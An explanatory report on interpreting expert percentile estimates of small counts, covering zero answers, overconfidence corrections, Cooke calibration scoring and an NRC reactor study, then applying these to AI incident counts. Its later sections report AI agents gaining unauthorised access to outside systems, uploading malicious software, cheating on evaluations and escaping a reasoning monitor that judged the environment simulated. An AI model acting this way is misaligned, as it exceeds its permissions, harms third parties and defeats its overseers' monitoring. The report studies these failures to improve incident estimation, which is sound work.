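An analyst can't improve the questions in a survey that has already closed. But if an expert gave 0, 2 and 10 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of an expected count, the analyst can still use the 2 and the 10 to judge what the 0 might stand for. Any such correction adds an assumption the expert never stated, so the analyst needs to know which results depend on it.

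### A check that needs only the other two answers

If the expert's beliefs are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, as in a lognormal distribution, the earlier formula for the median can be rearranged to give the lowest answer from the other two:

5th percentile = median² / 95th percentile

For answers of 0, 2 and 10, the check gives 4/10, or 0.4, which rounds to zero, so rounding alone could explain the expert's zero. For answers of 0, 5 and 20, it gives 25/20, or 1.25, which rounds to 1, so either the expert's zero is too low or one of the check's assumptions is wrong.

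The expert may have rounded more coarsely than the analyst assumes. Her answers of 0, 5 and 20 are all multiples of 5, and if she rounded to the nearest 5, her zero could mean any value below 2.5. She may also have answered about the count instead of the expected count. If her expected count follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 and a 95th percentile of 20, the chance of no incidents is 5.5%. The correct percentiles for the count are then 0, 5 and 21, which nearly match her answers.

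Her beliefs may also be lopsided. If she thinks new safeguards could work extremely well, her 5th percentile may lie much further below the median than the check implies. She may see a 5% chance that the developer will withdraw its agents, or she may simply have given the lowest possible value.

Passing the check does not prove that a zero is a rounded number either. If the expert rounded a median of 2.4 down to 2, the 5th percentile implied by 2.4 is 0.58, which rounds to 1 rather than zero. If her median is zero, the formula gives zero whatever her highest answer is.

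### Treating zero as "below one half"

If the analyst accepts that the expert rounded to the nearest whole number, her zero is a censored answer, which shows only that the true value lies between 0 and 0.5. The analyst can then fit a lognormal distribution without inventing a number to replace the zero. For 0, 2 and 10, the steps are:

1. Replace the 0 with the condition that the 5th percentile must be below 0.5.
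2. Fit the curve to the two positive answers. Its median is 2, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(10/2)/1.645 = 0.98, because the 95th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median.
3. Calculate the 5th percentile of the fitted curve, which is 2 × exp(−1.645 × 0.98), or 0.4.
4. Keep the curve, since 0.4 meets the condition. Its mean is 2 × exp(0.98²/2), or 3.2.

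The same curve matched the unrounded answers of the earlier expert who rounded 0.4 down to 0. It gives a 21% chance of a year without incidents.

For the answers 0, 5 and 20, the third step gives 1.25, which breaks the condition. The analyst could lower the 5th percentile to 0.5 by shifting the fitted median and 95th percentile as little as possible on the logarithmic scale. Least squares moves the median from 5 to 3.5 and the 95th percentile from 20 to 24. The mean hardly changes, from 7.1 to 6.9, but the chance of no incident rises from 5.5% to 14%. However, the curve no longer matches the expert's median, which she may have considered more carefully than her zero.

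A split lognormal avoids this by joining two half-curves at the median, each with its own spread. The upper half runs through 5 and 20 and the lower half through 0.5 and 5, so the curve still matches both positive answers. Its mean is 6.8. If the analyst lowers the 0.5 to 0.01, the mean falls only to 6.2, because the lower half does not affect the upper tail. The chance of no incident still rises from 12% to 29%.

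None of this applies if the expert answered about the count itself. The analyst then has to find a distribution for the rate that gives at least a 5% chance of no incidents and produces counts whose median and 95th percentile match the expert's.

### A separate probability of zero

Some experts mean that the expected count could really be zero, for instance because the developer might withdraw its agents. The analyst can represent this with a probability π that the expected count is exactly zero and a lognormal distribution otherwise. As with the two-part question, the overall percentile for a probability u above π is the percentile of the lognormal part at (u − π)/(1 − π). If π is 20%, the overall median is the 37.5th percentile of the lognormal part, and the overall 95th percentile is its 93.75th. A lognormal distribution with a median of 2.6 and a σ of 0.87 has a 37.5th percentile of 2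 and a 93.75th percentile of 10.

The table compares this model with the censored fit, for which π is zero. An expert with any of these beliefs would answer 0, 2 and 10 after rounding.

| Chance that the expected count is zero | Mean | Chance of no incident | Chance of no incident with ten times the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 | 21% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 26% | 10% |
| 20% | 3.1 | 32% | 20% |

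Any value of π up to almost 50% can reproduce the three answers, so they cannot show which model is right. O'Leary and colleagues preferred curves with two parameters partly because a curve with three would usually fit three answers too closely and leave no room for error in them. The problem is worse here because the model has three unknowns, but the expert has given only two definite numbers and a zero that fits almost any values of those unknowns.

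The choice of model hardly affects the mean, but it matters greatly if the analyst applies the result to a larger exposure. To choose between the models, the analyst needs information beyond the three percentiles, such as a reason the event might be impossible.

### Widening intervals for overconfidence

An analyst who suspects overconfidence can widen the expert's interval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this in a study of reactor accidents, the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008). Its method leaves the median m unchanged and moves each outer answer x further away from it:

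adjusted answer = m × (x/m)ᶜ

The exponent c depends on how often the analyst thinks such intervals contain the true value. If the expert's 90% intervals contain it only 60% of the time, her stated 95th percentile is actually an 80th percentile, which lies 0.84 standard deviations above the median on a normal curve. The 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so c must be 1.645/0.84, or about 1.95.

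With 0.4 in place of the zero, the formula changes answers of 0.4, 2 and 10 to 0.09, 2 and 46. But if the analyst leaves the zero as it is, only the highest answer changes, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

The analyst has then corrected only half of the distribution. Widening both halves of the curve through 0.4, 2 and 10 raises the chance of no incident from 21% to 29%, while widening only the upper half leaves it at 21%. The mean rises from 3.2 to between 12 and 13 in both cases. To correct both ends, the analyst must first replace the zero with a positive number, for example one from the censored fit, and the widened lower end will depend on that number.

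Widening can also change the result of the median-squared check. For answers of 0, 5 and 20, the same exponent raises the upper answer to 75, which lowers the implied 5th percentile from 25/20, or 1.25, to 25/75, or 0.33. A zero that seemed too low may therefore be reasonable, and the original upper answer may be the one that was too low.

It is hard to know how much to widen an expert's interval. The NRC cites research in which 90% intervals contained the true value only about 30% to 70% of the time. For the curve through 0.4, 2 and 10, the mean becomes 6.7 if the analyst assumes the interval has a 70% chance of containing the true value, 34 if they assume 50% and about 12,000 if they assume 30%. Most of this increase comes from the lognormal tail, and an expert who gives 10 as her highest answer does not expect thousands of incidents.

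Falconer and colleagues describe a way to correct an expert's estimates using her own record. Their method fits a statistical model of her typical errors to past estimates whose true values are now known, then uses it to adjust her new estimates. The method requires such a record, which seed questions can sometimes supply.

### Corrections in a study of reactor accidents

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a reactor loses cooling water through a break, such as a ruptured pipe. The NRC needed to know how often breaks of six sizes would occur. It had records of small breaks, but larger ones had never happened.

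The panel had twelve specialists from industry, consultancies, research laboratories, the Swedish nuclear regulator and elsewhere. After training in numerical judgement and group discussions of the technical issues, each panelist answered the questions in a separate day-long interview. Most questions asked for a ratio, such as how much more often one piping system would fail than a well-defined reference case. For each ratio, panelists gave a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The staff then multiplied the ratios by the frequencies of the reference cases and added up the results.

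Ratios suit events as rare as these breaks. The final estimate for the smallest breaks in boiling-water reactors, one of the two reactor types studied, was 6.5 per 10,000 years of plant operation. An expert who rounded to whole breaks per year would have answered zero to every question.

The frequency of a reference case could itself be based on a count of zero. One panelist, William Galyean, used a record of 2,647 reactor-years without a qualifying break. He combined it with a noninformative prior distribution, which in effect counted the zero as half a break and gave about 1.9 breaks per 10,000 reactor-years.

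The panelists' bounds were often asymmetric even on a logarithmic scale, so the NRC used split lognormal distributions. For the second-smallest breaks in boiling-water reactors, the median was typically 12 times the 5th percentile, but the 95th percentile was only 7 times the median. The median-squared formula would have put the 5th percentile too high. An expert on rare events can therefore fail the check just because she is less sure how low the frequency might be than how high it might be.

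Some upper bounds were as much as 1,000 times the middle value. At that ratio, the mean of a lognormal distribution would be 6,747 times its median. The staff cut the curves off at the 99.9th percentile when they calculated means, to keep the extreme tail from dominating.

The NRC tried several corrections for overconfidence. The most drastic treated every 90% interval as a 50% interval. For one size of break, this raised six of the nine panelists' means above one break per 1,000 years, and three of those above one per 100 years. The staff rejected this correction because these figures were far higher than operating experience suggested and the panelists had offered no reasons for them.

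The correction the staff adopted compared the panelists with one another. For each panelist, they calculated how many times larger the 95th percentile was than the median, and how many times larger the median was than the 5th percentile. They raised any ratio below the panel's geometric mean to that mean and left the others unchanged. This increased the group's mean frequencies by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9. The method doesn't require the analyst to choose a coverage figure, but it cannot detect overconfidence that the whole panel shares.

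It would also fail if a panelist's 5th percentile were zero. The median divided by zero is infinite, so the geometric mean of the panel's ratios would be infinite too. Increasing everyone else's ratio to that mean would set all their 5th percentiles to zero.

The method of pooling the panelists' results changed the estimates much more than correcting for overconfidence did. The main estimates used the geometric mean. An ordinary average gave mean frequencies between 1.5 and 41 times higher before any correction for overconfidence. The gap was largest for breaks of more than 25,000 gallons a minute in boiling-water reactors, where the corrected estimates were 7.3 per million years with the geometric mean and 260 with the ordinary average. This gap was largely due to one panelist, who expected the failure of certain large pipes to lead directly to a bigger accident.

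The NRC argues that a group estimate should lie near the middle of the individual estimates, and that an average dominated by one or two people fails to do this. But the panelist with the highest estimate had a specific technical reason for it, and a geometric mean gives that estimate little weight even if the reason is correct. The report does not recommend one set of estimates for every purpose, and the staff considered the full range of results when they chose a break size for a proposed safety rule.

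Operating records allow only a limited test of the panel's estimates. For the smallest breaks, the panel's estimate was less than 20% above the recorded frequency in boiling-water reactors and about twice the recorded frequency in pressurized-water reactors. However, many panelists had started from operating experience, so the agreement is not independent evidence that they were right. For the larger breaks, where the choice of pooling method mattered most, there were no events to compare with the estimates.

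### Does a correction replace the expert's belief?

One objection to all these methods is that they replace the expert's belief with the analyst's. If an expert answers 0, 2 and 10 and the analyst changes the 0 to 0.4 by assuming symmetry, a reader of the final report may mistake 0.4 for the expert's judgement. The correction also removes real information if she answered zero because she knew that the developer might withdraw its agents. Widening goes further, since it attributes to her a figure of 46 incidents a year that she may never have considered.

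However, an analyst who leaves the answers alone still has to make assumptions. Fitting a lognormal distribution means deciding how to treat an answer of zero, because the distribution only covers positive values. Every other family of curves also requires assumptions about the values between and beyond the expert's three answers. The analyst can at least make the choice visible by reporting results under several treatments, as in the table for answers of 0, 2 and 10.

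| Treatment | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance of no incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero means "below one half" | 3.2 | 10 | 21% |
| Zero replaced with 0.01, split lognormal | 2.9 | 10 | 37% |
| 20% chance that the expected count is zero | 3.1 | 10 | 32% |
| Zero means "below one half", both ends widened for 60% coverage | 12 | 46 | 29% |

As long as the curve keeps the expert's median and 95th percentile, changing how the zero is treated has little effect on the mean. Overconfidence at the upper end affects the mean much more. More work on the highest answer is therefore useful when a decision depends on the average number of incidents, and more work on the zero when it depends on the chance of a quiet year.

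If the analyst can still reach the expert, asking her again is better than any of these treatments. The NRC staff sometimes had to fill in bounds that panelists had left out, and they required the panelists to confirm the numbers or supply their own. One panelist gave only an overall estimate for piping, which the staff divided among the systems by number of welds. He never confirmed this division, and the report warns readers not to treat it as his opinion.

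If an expert answered zero, the analyst could ask her, "Could the long-run average be exactly zero, and if so, why? If not, what small number would you give instead?" It is better not to mention 0.4 before she answers, because she may just agree with it. The analyst should keep her original answers so that readers can see what she changed.

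## How can the calibration of count estimates be tested?

Before widening an expert's intervals, an analyst needs to know how often they contain the true value. The analyst can test this with seed questions, such as "How many incidents of this type did the database list for last March?" The expert does not know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. After enough questions, the analyst can compare the expert's percentiles with the answers. For small counts, however, the usual comparison can hide overconfidence or make a well-calibrated expert look poorly calibrated.

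### Intervals that start at zero

A correct 90% interval that starts at zero can miss only at its upper end, so it contains the count at least 95% of the time. The percentage is often higher because counts are whole numbers. For Poisson counts with expected values of 0.5, 1 and 2, the correct intervals are 0 to 2, 0 to 3 and 0 to 5, and each contains the count about 98% of the time.

Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for 40 counts, all the intervals start at zero, and 35 of them contain the outcome. The other five outcomes must be above her 95th percentiles, because counts cannot fall below zero. If those percentiles were correct, each interval would have at most a 5% chance of missing, and the chance of five or more misses would be at most 4.8%, so her upper answers are probably too low. Comparing her 87.5% hit rate with 90% would not reveal this, because someone whose intervals miss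 10% of the time would have a 37% chance of five or more misses in 40.

The lower end is harder to test. If her 5th percentile of zero is correct on all 40 questions, each question has at least a 5% chance of an outcome of zero. An analyst who sees no such outcome may suspect that she wrote zero out of habit, but this result has up to a 13% chance of occurring even if she is correct. That chance falls below 5% only with 59 or more questions. The analyst needs far fewer if the expert also gives the chance of no event. If she says 20% every time and is correct, the chance of seeing no zeros in 14 questions is below 5%.

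### Cooke's calibration score

The best-known test uses all three percentiles at once. As Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, describes it, the expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible values into four groups, which should receive 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the outcomes. The analyst then takes four steps:

1. Count the share of outcomes in each group, s₁ to s₄.
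2. Compare these with the expected shares, p₁ to p₄, using the relative information I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). This is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. An empty group adds nothing to the sum.
3. Multiply I by 2N, where N is the number of questions.
4. Find the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least this large. This probability is the calibration score.

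The chi-square distribution describes roughly how large the result of step 3 would be by chance if the expert's percentiles were correct and the questions independent. A score near 1 means the outcomes fit her percentiles well, and a score near 0 means such a poor fit would rarely occur if her percentiles were correct.

With ten questions, the best possible result is one outcome in each outer group and four in each middle group. The relative information is then 0.044, step 3 gives 0.89, and the score is 0.83. A score of exactly 1 requires at least 20 questions, because 5% of any smaller number is not a whole number.

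Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between high scores, partly because the chi-square approximation is poor with ten questions. They compare an expert who scores 0.83 with one who gives the same answers except for four medians, which equal the true values. An outcome equal to the median counts as below it, so the second expert's shares of outcomes in the four ranges are 10%, 60%, 20% and 10%, and the score is only 0.39. Such ties are rare for quantities like distances but common for small counts. An expert who correctly expects 2 incidents on average, and gives 2 as the median, will see exactly 2 incidents 27% of the time.

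### Which group does a zero belong to?

If the 5th percentile is zero and no event occurs, the outcome equals the percentile, and the analyst needs a rule for which group to put it in. Cooke puts such outcomes in the lowest group, though the opposite rule would put them in the next group up.

An expert might give 5th percentiles that are all zero and all correct, with outcomes that divide at her medians and 95th percentiles exactly as expected. Under the opposite rule, the lowest group is always empty, and the four groups hold 0%, 50%, 45% and 5% of the outcomes. Her score is 0.24 on 40 questions and 0.0001 on 200. Her answers are equally good in both cases, but the additional questions make the empty group look like strong evidence against her.

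Cooke's own rule avoids the problem only if the chance of no event is close to 5%. If that chance is 20%, the lowest group contains 20% of the outcomes instead of 5%, and the next group contains 30% instead of 45%. The table shows the same perfect expert's scores under both rules.

| Chance of no event in each question | Zeros in the lowest group, 40 questions | Same, 200 questions | Zeros in the next group, 40 questions | Same, 200 questions |
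|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |
| 20% | 0.006 | Below 10⁻¹² | 0.24 | 0.0001 |

Real counts also produce ties at the other two percentiles. An expert who is certain, and right, that the expected count is 2 answers 0, 2 and 5. Under Cooke's rule, the four groups should receive 13.5%, 54.1%, 30.7% and 1.7% of the outcomes. If they do, she scores 0.048 on 40 questions, just below the 0.05 that analysts often treat as the minimum for good calibration.

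Hanea and Nane describe the method for continuous quantities, for which ties have zero probability, so none of this is a mistake in the method as they describe it. Cooke proposed a separate version for discrete quantities, in which experts give a probability for each possible state, but it has rarely been used and needs many more seed questions. Excalibur, the standard software for the method, does not include this version.

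Excalibur also requires the three percentiles to increase strictly, so it cannot accept 0, 0 and 2, the correct answers for an expected count of 0.5. When experts estimate a percentage and give 0% or 100% as an outer percentile, analysts usually move it by a tiny amount such as 10⁻⁸. An analyst who does the same with the two zeros has to choose between raising the median and lowering the 5th percentile. Raising the median to 10⁻⁸ puts outcomes of zero in the lowest group, while lowering the 5th percentile to −10⁻⁸ puts them in the next group. About 61% of outcomes are zero at this rate, so the choice determines which group most outcomes fall in.

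### Spreading a zero over a range of probabilities

Statisticians who test forecasts of counts have a remedy for ties. For a continuous quantity, they find the forecast's chance of a value no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A count of y instead covers a whole range of chances, from F(y − 1) to F(y), where F is the forecast's chance of at most that many events. As *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* explains, one can draw a random number from this range:

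u = F(y − 1) + V × (F(y) − F(y − 1))

Here V is a random number between 0 and 1. This formula is the randomised probability transform, and its values are again spread evenly if the forecasts are right.

For the expert who is certain of an expected count of 2, the chance of no event is 0.135. If no event occurs and the draw V is 0.3, u is 0.3 × 0.135, or about 0.04. This is below 0.05, so the outcome belongs in the lowest group. If V is 0.6, u is about 0.08 and the outcome belongs in the next group. A zero has a 37% chance of landing in the lowest group, so that group's expected share is 37% of 13.5%, which is the required 5%. The draws resolve ties at the median and the 95th percentile in the same way. The expected shares of the four groups therefore return to 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, and the analyst can use Cooke's score as before.

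The drawback of the random draw is that the same answers and outcomes can produce different scores. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a nonrandomised version that spreads each outcome over its range instead of drawing one point from it. A zero then adds 0.37 of an outcome to the lowest group and 0.63 to the next. This works well for graphing how the outcomes are distributed. But the shares vary less than shares of whole outcomes would, so using them in Cooke's formula would make scores too high. For a formal test, an analyst can repeat the random draw many times and report the spread of scores.

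Both versions need F(0), the chance of no event. If an expert gives only the percentiles 0, 2 and 5, we know only that this chance is at least 5% and below 50%, which is another reason to ask for it directly.

### Scoring rules for counts

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if an expert minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. Czado and colleagues proposed several proper rules for counts. The simplest is the logarithmic score, −ln P(y), where P(y) is the forecast probability of the count that occurred. The table shows this score for the three earlier experts with a mean of 2, all of whom gave zero as the 5th percentile.

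| Count that occurs | Certain of 2 | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.52 | 2.23 |
| 8 | 7.06 | 5.30 | 4.22 |

Expert B, who is very unsure of the rate, does best if the year is either quiet or very bad, while the expert who is certain of the rate does best if the count is 2. The scores can thus distinguish between experts who gave the same 5th percentile. However, they give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned a 0% chance to something that then happens. If experts are likely to round small probabilities to 0%, an analyst can use the ranked probability score instead. It adds up (F(k) − 1)² for every k from the outcome upwards and F(k)² for every k below it, so wrongly assigning 0% to one outcome adds only a limited amount to the penalty.

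The Dawid–Sebastiani score is a poor choice for testing forecasts of zero events because it uses only the forecast's mean and variance. If no event occurs, it gives nearly the same penalty to the expert who is certain of a rate of 2 (2.69) and to expert B (2.70), although the first put the chance of no event at 14% and expert B put it at 45%. The score is included in the software that Probst and Liboschik document in *scoring {tscount}*.

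An analyst who has only percentiles can score each one separately. For a 5th percentile q and an outcome y, the penalty is 0.05 × (y − q) if the outcome is at or above q and 0.95 × (q − y) if it is below. Suppose the expected count is 10, for which the correct 5th percentile is 5. An expert who answers 5 has an average penalty of 0.29, and one who answers zero has an average penalty of 0.50. The difference adds up over many questions, even if no outcome is zero. But the penalties are in units of incidents, so questions about large counts will dominate the total unless the analyst rescales the penalties.

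A low penalty alone does not show good calibration, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. Wei and Held (2014) turned proper scoring rules into formal tests of calibration in *Calibration tests for count data*. In simulations, their tests rarely rejected correct forecasts and often detected miscalibrated ones. The tests also detected miscalibrated forecasts of weekly cases of meningococcal disease in Germany.

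### Giving better experts more weight

Analysts can also use the results to combine the experts' estimates. In Cooke's method, an expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher when her percentiles place most of the probability in a small range. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst uses these weights to average the remaining experts' probabilities, and chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

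Many experts do badly on these tests. Of 530 experts in the studies that Cooke examined, only 140 had calibration scores above 0.05. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in earlier studies scored below that level. Combined distributions did much better. Across 74 studies, only 6.7% of them scored below 0.05, whether the weights were equal or based on performance.

Hanea and Nane compared the two kinds of weights in 63 studies with at least ten seed questions each. Performance weights gave clearly better calibration in 51% of the studies and equal weights in 8%, with no clear difference in the rest. Performance weights also produced more informative distributions in most studies. But this comparison favours performance weights, because it used the same questions to set the weights and to test the result. Hanea and Nane cite a 2017 analysis in which Colson and Cooke tested the weights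 on questions not used to set them and reached the same conclusion.

Hanea and Nane cite critics of this evidence, including Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who argued in 2015 that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights are useful. Hanea and Nane say that equal weights often give a good central estimate, and that the case for unequal weights rests on how well they describe uncertainty. They also describe a defence study in which three experts each had the best possible calibration score, but combining their estimates gave a worse result than any one expert's estimates alone.

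Small counts add a problem that these comparisons do not address. With a cut-off of 0.05 and 40 seed questions, the expert who correctly answered 0, 2 and 5 would score 0.048 and receive no weight. The information score can be distorted even more. Suppose the panel's answers to a question run from 0 to 10, and the method extends this range by 10% at each end, to −1 and 11. An expert who answers 0, 1 and 3 has an information score of 1.05. If another expert answers 0, 0 and 2 and the analyst changes her median to 0.00000001, her score is 9.3, because the method then places 45% of her probability between 0 and 0.00000001. Her weight depends on her average score over all questions, but a few such answers could dominate that average, since averages for the 322 experts ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81.

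Until someone has tested performance weights on small counts, equal weights are the safer choice for incident estimates. The analyst can still use seed questions to find experts whose upper answers are consistently too low.

### Seed questions about AI incidents

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions about future values in the same field as the main questions. Past values are acceptable if the experts do not know them, and past values from a neighbouring field are a last resort. The questions should have the same form as the main ones and should make experts reason about uncertainty instead of recalling facts. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15.

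Analysts can draw test questions from public databases of AI incidents. For example, an analyst could ask in October 2026, "How many incidents from November 2026 will the AI Incident Database list on 1 March 2027?" Questions about the past give results immediately, but experts could look up the answers, so Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator present, at least by video.

Monthly totals are too large to test answers of zero. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, or about 30 a month. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news in many languages, reached 435 in January 2026 alone. An expert might predict such totals well and still give unjustified zeros for rare events. Seed questions about narrower categories would be a better test. A type of incident that makes up less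 than a tenth of the database's total has an expected count below 3 a month, so zero may be the correct 5th percentile. An analyst could also ask how many incidents the database will list for each of 60 companies over a quarter, which would give enough questions to test the lower end of the estimates.

However, the 60 answers are not independent tests if the same news story or surge in AI use affects many companies. Twelve monthly totals have this problem too, because an expert who underestimates the year's growth may be too low every month. Asking more experts doesn't help much, because ten experts who answer 15 seed questions give 150 answers about only 15 outcomes.

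### What public totals measure

The correct answer to a seed question about a database can change after the expert gives her estimate. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 123 incidents in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 233 in 2024 and called this an increase of 56.4%, which implies 149 for 2023. The total for 2023 had therefore grown by 21% between the two reports. If an expert had given 135 as her 95th percentile, the count would have been below it in the first report but above it in the second. The question therefore needs to state the date on which the analyst will read the database.

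Such revisions also affect estimates of growth. The increase from 2023 to 2024, when the total was 233, is 89% using the original 2023 figure of 123, but 56.4% using the revised figure of 149. The 2025 total of 362 may understate recent growth if editors are still adding incidents from that year. If it also rose by 21%, it would reach about 440.

More importantly, the totals include only incidents that somebody reported and an editor accepted. They depend on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm and what share of the harm reaches the database. The rise from 149 to 362 could mean that incidents became 2.4 times as common, or that their number stayed the same while the share reaching the database rose from, say, 10% to 24%. The totals alone are not enough to tell which happened. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the database's coverage is skewed towards English-language media and highly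 visible incidents.

The choice of database also affects the count. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the records of three public databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository, and the other 6,129 from the OECD monitor. The databases define incidents differently, and companies have no general duty to report incidents publicly. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, call the AI Index totals severe underestimates and blame commercial disincentives and high legal thresholds for reporting.

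A good record on these seed questions therefore shows that an expert can predict what a particular database will list. An expert who follows the news closely may do this well but know little about incidents that stay inside companies. Another who knows those incidents well may predict the database's totals badly because she misjudges how many will become public. If the analyst wants estimates of all incidents, weighting the experts by these scores could favour the one who knows less about unpublicised incidents.

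## How good are incident estimates from AI developers' own staff?

Employees of AI developers are most likely to know about incidents that stay inside companies, but no published survey appears to have asked them for percentiles of an incident count. The closest surveys covered other topics. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what developers should do, and 51 replied. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* describes a survey about threats to humanity's survival that went to about 117 people, including staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, and received 44 replies. An analyst therefore has to judge staff estimates from indirect evidence, such as how many incidents developers have overlooked and how well technical workers answer other questions about their work.

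### Incidents that occur and incidents that someone detects

Suppose a developer's agents overstep twice a year on average, and monitoring has a one-in-four chance of catching each incident, independently of the others. Monitoring then detects an average of 0.5 incidents a year, and the chance of a year with no detected incident is exp(−0.5), or 61%. The chance of a year with no incident at all is only 13.5%. Monitoring misses an average of 1.5 incidents a year, however many it detects, so after a year with no detected incident there is still a 78% chance that at least one occurred. An employee who sincerely reports "none last year" will therefore usually be wrong.

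Forecasts will also be too low if the employee thinks only of detected incidents. For an expected count of 10, the correct 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 5, 10 and 15. If monitoring catches one incident in four, the percentiles of the detected count are 0, 2 and 5. These three numbers are consistent with one another, so the analyst could not tell from them that the employee had left out undetected incidents.

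A developer can miss most incidents even if each of its safeguards works moderately well. If it reviews half of its agents' transcripts (the records of what they wrote and did), its monitor flags two-thirds of the incidents in them, and human reviewers accept three-quarters of those flags, it counts only a quarter of all incidents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged similar weaknesses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Its human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, although those warnings concerned flawed training environments, not incidents.

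### How Anthropic's count changed

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks. They contained a fourth incident, from January. An employee asked in June how many such incidents had occurred that year could honestly have answered zero, although the January incident had already happened.

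Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is useful but limited evidence that the count is complete. A search with only a 50% chance of catching each such incident would find all four again one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The search also targeted internet access and serious harm, so it does not count every time an agent overstepped.

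The one-in-four calculation assumes that every incident is equally likely to be caught, which may be wrong. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have caught two but missed the one that worried the company most, in which a model uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. If serious incidents are harder to detect than minor ones, employees who rely on their company's records will undercount the serious ones most.

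Even for these incidents, the count depends on the definition. One of the four consisted of four test runs that attacked the same target, so an employee could answer either four incidents or seven runs. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and in each case a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible, so someone counting underlying faults might report fewer than four.

### What outsiders can see

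People outside the companies have even less information. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other 2 anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which are its reports on its models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This sevenfold difference may reflect only how much each company published, so it is not a reliable measure of how often their agents overstep.

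METR also selected its own 18 cases because they were interesting, from evaluations in which it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. The catalogue can therefore show what kinds of incidents happen but not how often. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, but an agent that did so would be less likely to appear in the catalogue.

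A larger catalogue, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), contains 199 incidents, of which 28 come from vendors' own evaluations. Among the incidents it classes as eligible, the number without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. A forecaster who treated 13 as a steady yearly rate would have given 19 as the 95th percentile for 2026. The increase could reflect worse behaviour, greater use of agents or more disclosure. Employees can help separate these explanations because they can see how much their own company uses its agents and how closely it monitors them.

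### A survey of 16 Anthropic employees

METR has examined in detail one survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on their answers to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. The survey was about the model's abilities rather than the number of incidents, but a survey about incidents could easily have the same weaknesses.

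METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) treats the answer options as a significant problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 0.1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. Similarly, experts who give zero as the 5th percentile of a count may differ widely in how likely they think zero is. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting employees state any percentage.

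METR also considered calibration a significant problem. Its own experiments had made it sceptical of people's survey answers about how AI affects their work. It especially doubted that employees who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might achieve. Forecasting rare incidents may be equally difficult, because most employees will have little experience of them.

METR rated the survey's framing as a minor issue. The title mentioned ASL-4, a capability level in Anthropic's safety policy, and the opening stated that employees' answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached that level. The most important question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might lead employees to understate what the model could do. An incident survey that began "We want to confirm that serious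 incidents are rare" might likewise lead staff to understate the number of incidents.

The small sample was another minor issue. If 10% of a company's staff know of a problem, a random sample of 16 employees has a 19% chance of including none of them. A larger sample would reduce that chance, but it would not fix a question that everyone finds misleading.

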